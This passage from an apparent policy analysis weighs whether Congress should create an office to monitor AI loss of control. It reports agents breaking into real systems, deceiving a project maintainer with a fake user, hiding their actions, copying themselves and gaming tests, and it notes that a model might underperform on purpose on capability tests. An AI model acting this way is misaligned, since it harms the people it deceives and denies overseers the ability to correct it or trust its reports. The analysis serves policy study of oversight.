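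Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI agents can yet do open-ended research, because expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that agents wrote in their first tests. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. Both may be right, since Kapoor and colleagues already accept that AI has advanced rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to check, and proofs are among the easiest results to check.

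Their point that organizations change slowly is convincing for most of AI's effects. A hospital, for example, may take years to change its procedures to use AI well. The point is less reassuring about loss of control, because an AI agent could break into the hospital's computers even if the hospital had not adopted AI.

Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to reform, and they want to test claims about self-improving AI so that people get early warning. A federal office with a duty to monitor AI would serve both aims, although neither requires a regulator.

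### What the October 2026 review found

The two sides disagree mostly about how strong the evidence is and how much warning there will be. The review that Uuk and colleagues published in October 2026 is the most systematic attempt to settle the first question. They identified eight traits that, according to earlier research, an AI system would need to escape human control, and found 19 studies that tested for them.

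They then asked whether each study really measured the trait, whether it covered the whole trait, and whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. Three of the researchers separately scored each answer as reasonable, cautionary or insufficient, and settled disagreements by majority vote. They classed a study's evidence as "speculative" if any answer was scored "insufficient", whatever the study had found.

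Because such scoring is subjective, they also worked out how a stricter and a more lenient scorer might have judged each trait. Some studies tested several traits, so there are more than 19 assessments.

| Trait | Assessments | Strict scoring | Their own scoring | Lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting independently toward goals | 3 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Copying itself | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
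| Learning the wrong goal | 1 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Persuading people | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Gaming its rewards | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Resisting shutdown | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Understanding its own situation | 6 | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |
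| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

The evidence is strongest for deception, which even a strict scorer would call weakly plausible. Most of the studies, however, prompted or strongly steered the models toward deceiving people.

Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favors striking results, and the lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI rules. Both could have led the review to exaggerate the danger, so its cautious verdict is more believable. But the review did not estimate how the traits might work together, and a model that can both deceive its testers and copy itself may be much more dangerous than a model that can do only one.

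They advise governments to keep investing in the ability to test models, without dismissing the risk or reacting with "short-term alarm". They note that South Korea's AI safety institute, unlike CAISI, has loss of control in its mandate.

They also want regulators to expect less evidence for risks with complicated causes, because such risks tend to look less proven even when they are equally dangerous. This is reasonable for cheap measures like monitoring, but for expensive ones it could justify heavy spending to prevent almost any imaginable disaster.

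### What the 2026 incidents add

Uuk and colleagues stopped searching for studies in August 2025, and some of their judgments already look out of date. They found it weakly implausible that models understand their own situation, but in April 2026 an agent in a sealed British test worked out who was testing it. The May demonstration of self-replication also came too late for the review.

The breakouts matter most because they happened on real systems, which no experiment in the review could reproduce convincingly. A UN panel of 40 experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, examined the Hugging Face breach in September. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its co-chair Bengio said that the three conditions for loss of control had all been present together outside a laboratory. The panel concluded that OpenAI had overlooked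 basic security practices. It was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

The British institute's own incident on GitHub shows that an agent may deceive a person who gets in its way. Christiano told the Toronto audience that when the project's maintainer resisted, the Claude agent used a fake user to make its request look reasonable.

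The incidents show that agents sometimes attack real systems and deceive real people without anyone telling them to, and that a leading developer can miss this for weeks. They do not show that an agent can stay out of human control once people start looking for it. OpenAI shut its agents down after finding them, and there is no sign that any had copied itself. The agents also seem to have been trying to pass tests, a much narrower goal than taking over. The UN panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

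People who favor waiting could reasonably say that the system worked because the first serious breakout was small and gave everyone a warning, but this defense depends on someone noticing such warnings. Government officials heard about the Hugging Face breach only after it was over. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI can do, in which case the next warning might go unnoticed.

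### An office now or in three years?

A rough calculation helps to show what the two sides would have to believe. Suppose Congress could create the office in January 2027 or January 2030, and that it would need a year to become useful either way. Starting early would then buy three extra years of protection, from 2028 through 2030. It would be worth doing if

p × r × L > C

where p is the chance of a disastrous loss of control in those three years, r is the share of that risk the office would remove, L is the damage, and C is the extra cost of starting early.

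Let the damage be $1 trillion, roughly 3% of what the American economy produces in a year. That would be a terrible event, but one the country could recover from. The office would cost $87 million a year, as estimated earlier. The other figures are guesses, chosen to find out which ones matter:

- A full regulator removes 20% of the risk. It costs companies and their customers $2 billion a year in paperwork and delayed products. Starting early also creates a 20% chance of bad rules that do another $10 billion of damage.
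- An office that only monitors removes 5% of the risk, because it can warn people but not stop anyone. Reporting to it costs companies $50 million a year.

| | Full regulator | Monitoring only |
|---|---|---|
| Running the office for three years | $0.26 billion | $0.26 billion |
| Costs to companies and customers | $6 billion | $0.15 billion |
| Expected cost of bad rules | $2 billion | None |
| Total cost of starting early | $8.3 billion | $0.4 billion |
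| Damage avoided if the risk is 1% | $2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Damage avoided if the risk is 5% | $10 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Damage avoided if the risk is 10% | $20 billion | $5 billion |
| Risk at which starting early breaks even | 4.1% | 0.8% |

The probability of disaster is the assumption most likely to change the answer. At 5%, Congress should create the full regulator now, and at 1% it should wait. Published estimates support either choice. Bensinger and colleagues recount that Hinton once suggested telling governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, which is about 1.6% for any three years if the risk is spread evenly. Franzen reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, or at least 3% for three years. Christiano's estimate is many times higher, while some skeptics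 would put the chance close to zero.

These estimates mostly concern outcomes far worse than a trillion-dollar disaster, so they cannot simply replace p. Counting extinction would make L so large that even a tiny probability would favor acting. The calculation excludes extinction because that argument could justify nearly any policy, including bad ones.

The break-even points also depend on other assumptions. If the damage were only $100 billion, the full regulator would break even at a 41% risk and the monitoring office at about 8%. If the regulator removed only 10% of the risk, perhaps because it could not hire good people, its break-even point would double. By contrast, tripling the office's own budget would raise the full regulator's break-even point only from 4.1% to 4.4%.

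So someone who thinks the risk is about 2% could consistently support a monitoring office now and oppose a full regulator until there is more evidence.

### A duty to monitor

Under the most modest compromise, Congress would order an agency to monitor the risk of loss of control and let it inspect developers' records, but would not let it write rules or halt a developer's work. This meets most objections to acting early, because the agency could not impose a bad rule and companies would have less reason to capture it. The agency would also collect the evidence that people who favor waiting say they need.

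Supporters of early action would get trained staff and a better chance of hearing about a dangerous test. But if an inspector had learned of OpenAI's alarm on June 27 and disagreed with the decision to continue, the inspector could only have told superiors, who had no clear power to stop the test. Monitoring also has to include a right of access. Without one, the office would see only what companies chose to show it, and its reassuring reports might do more harm than good.

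An office whose only job is to look for danger has a reason to exaggerate what it finds, because alarm brings it money and powers. Publishing its methods and letting outside researchers check its results would help counter this.

### Powers that switch on

Congress could also write stronger powers into law now but let them take effect only when AI reaches a stated level of capability. Companies already make similar promises. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many of these frameworks say what the company will do if a model becomes able to do something dangerous. A law might let an agency halt training runs once an official test had shown that a model could copy itself out of a well-defended network without help.

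This looks like the fairest compromise, because both sides would agree in advance on what counts as enough evidence, but it is hard to do well. Bengio and colleagues find it difficult to say what level of capability would justify compulsory measures, and abilities may combine in ways that nobody has tested. A model might also deliberately do badly on a capability test.

AI capabilities can also improve quickly. Within a few months, OpenAI's models went from never beating the British institute's hardest simulated network to beating it every time. If Congress waited for a result like that before hiring inspectors, the inspectors would start work several models too late. The trigger should therefore give new powers to an office that is already staffed.

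The two sides might also struggle to agree on what should trigger the law. Agents have already taken over outside computers without permission, so a law triggered by this would take effect at once. People who want to wait could fairly object that this amounts to acting now. A more demanding trigger would satisfy them, but it might not be met until an AI system was already very hard to stop.

### Powers that expire

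A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless Congress renews it. Such a clause directly addresses the fear that early rules will become permanent, and several of the AI bills have one, with terms of three to seven years.

Expiry dates can also end a useful program by accident. In 2006 Congress let Homeland Security regulate security at high-risk chemical plants for three years, then repeatedly extended the program. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension, but Senator Rand Paul objected and the program lapsed. CISA, which ran it, lost its authority to inspect the plants, although no one had shown that the danger had passed.

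Experienced researchers might also decline to join an AI office that could close in three years, and a company could drag out a court case until the law expired. If the rules took 18 months to take effect, as most would under the SAFE AI Act, a three-year law would leave only 18 months to learn whether they worked.

Congress could reduce these problems by making the duty to monitor permanent and letting only the stronger powers expire. The expiration period could begin when those powers first take effect, and a one-year automatic extension would keep one senator's objection from ending them. Supporters of waiting would still get a vote on whether the powers had proved worthwhile, informed by several years of the office's findings.
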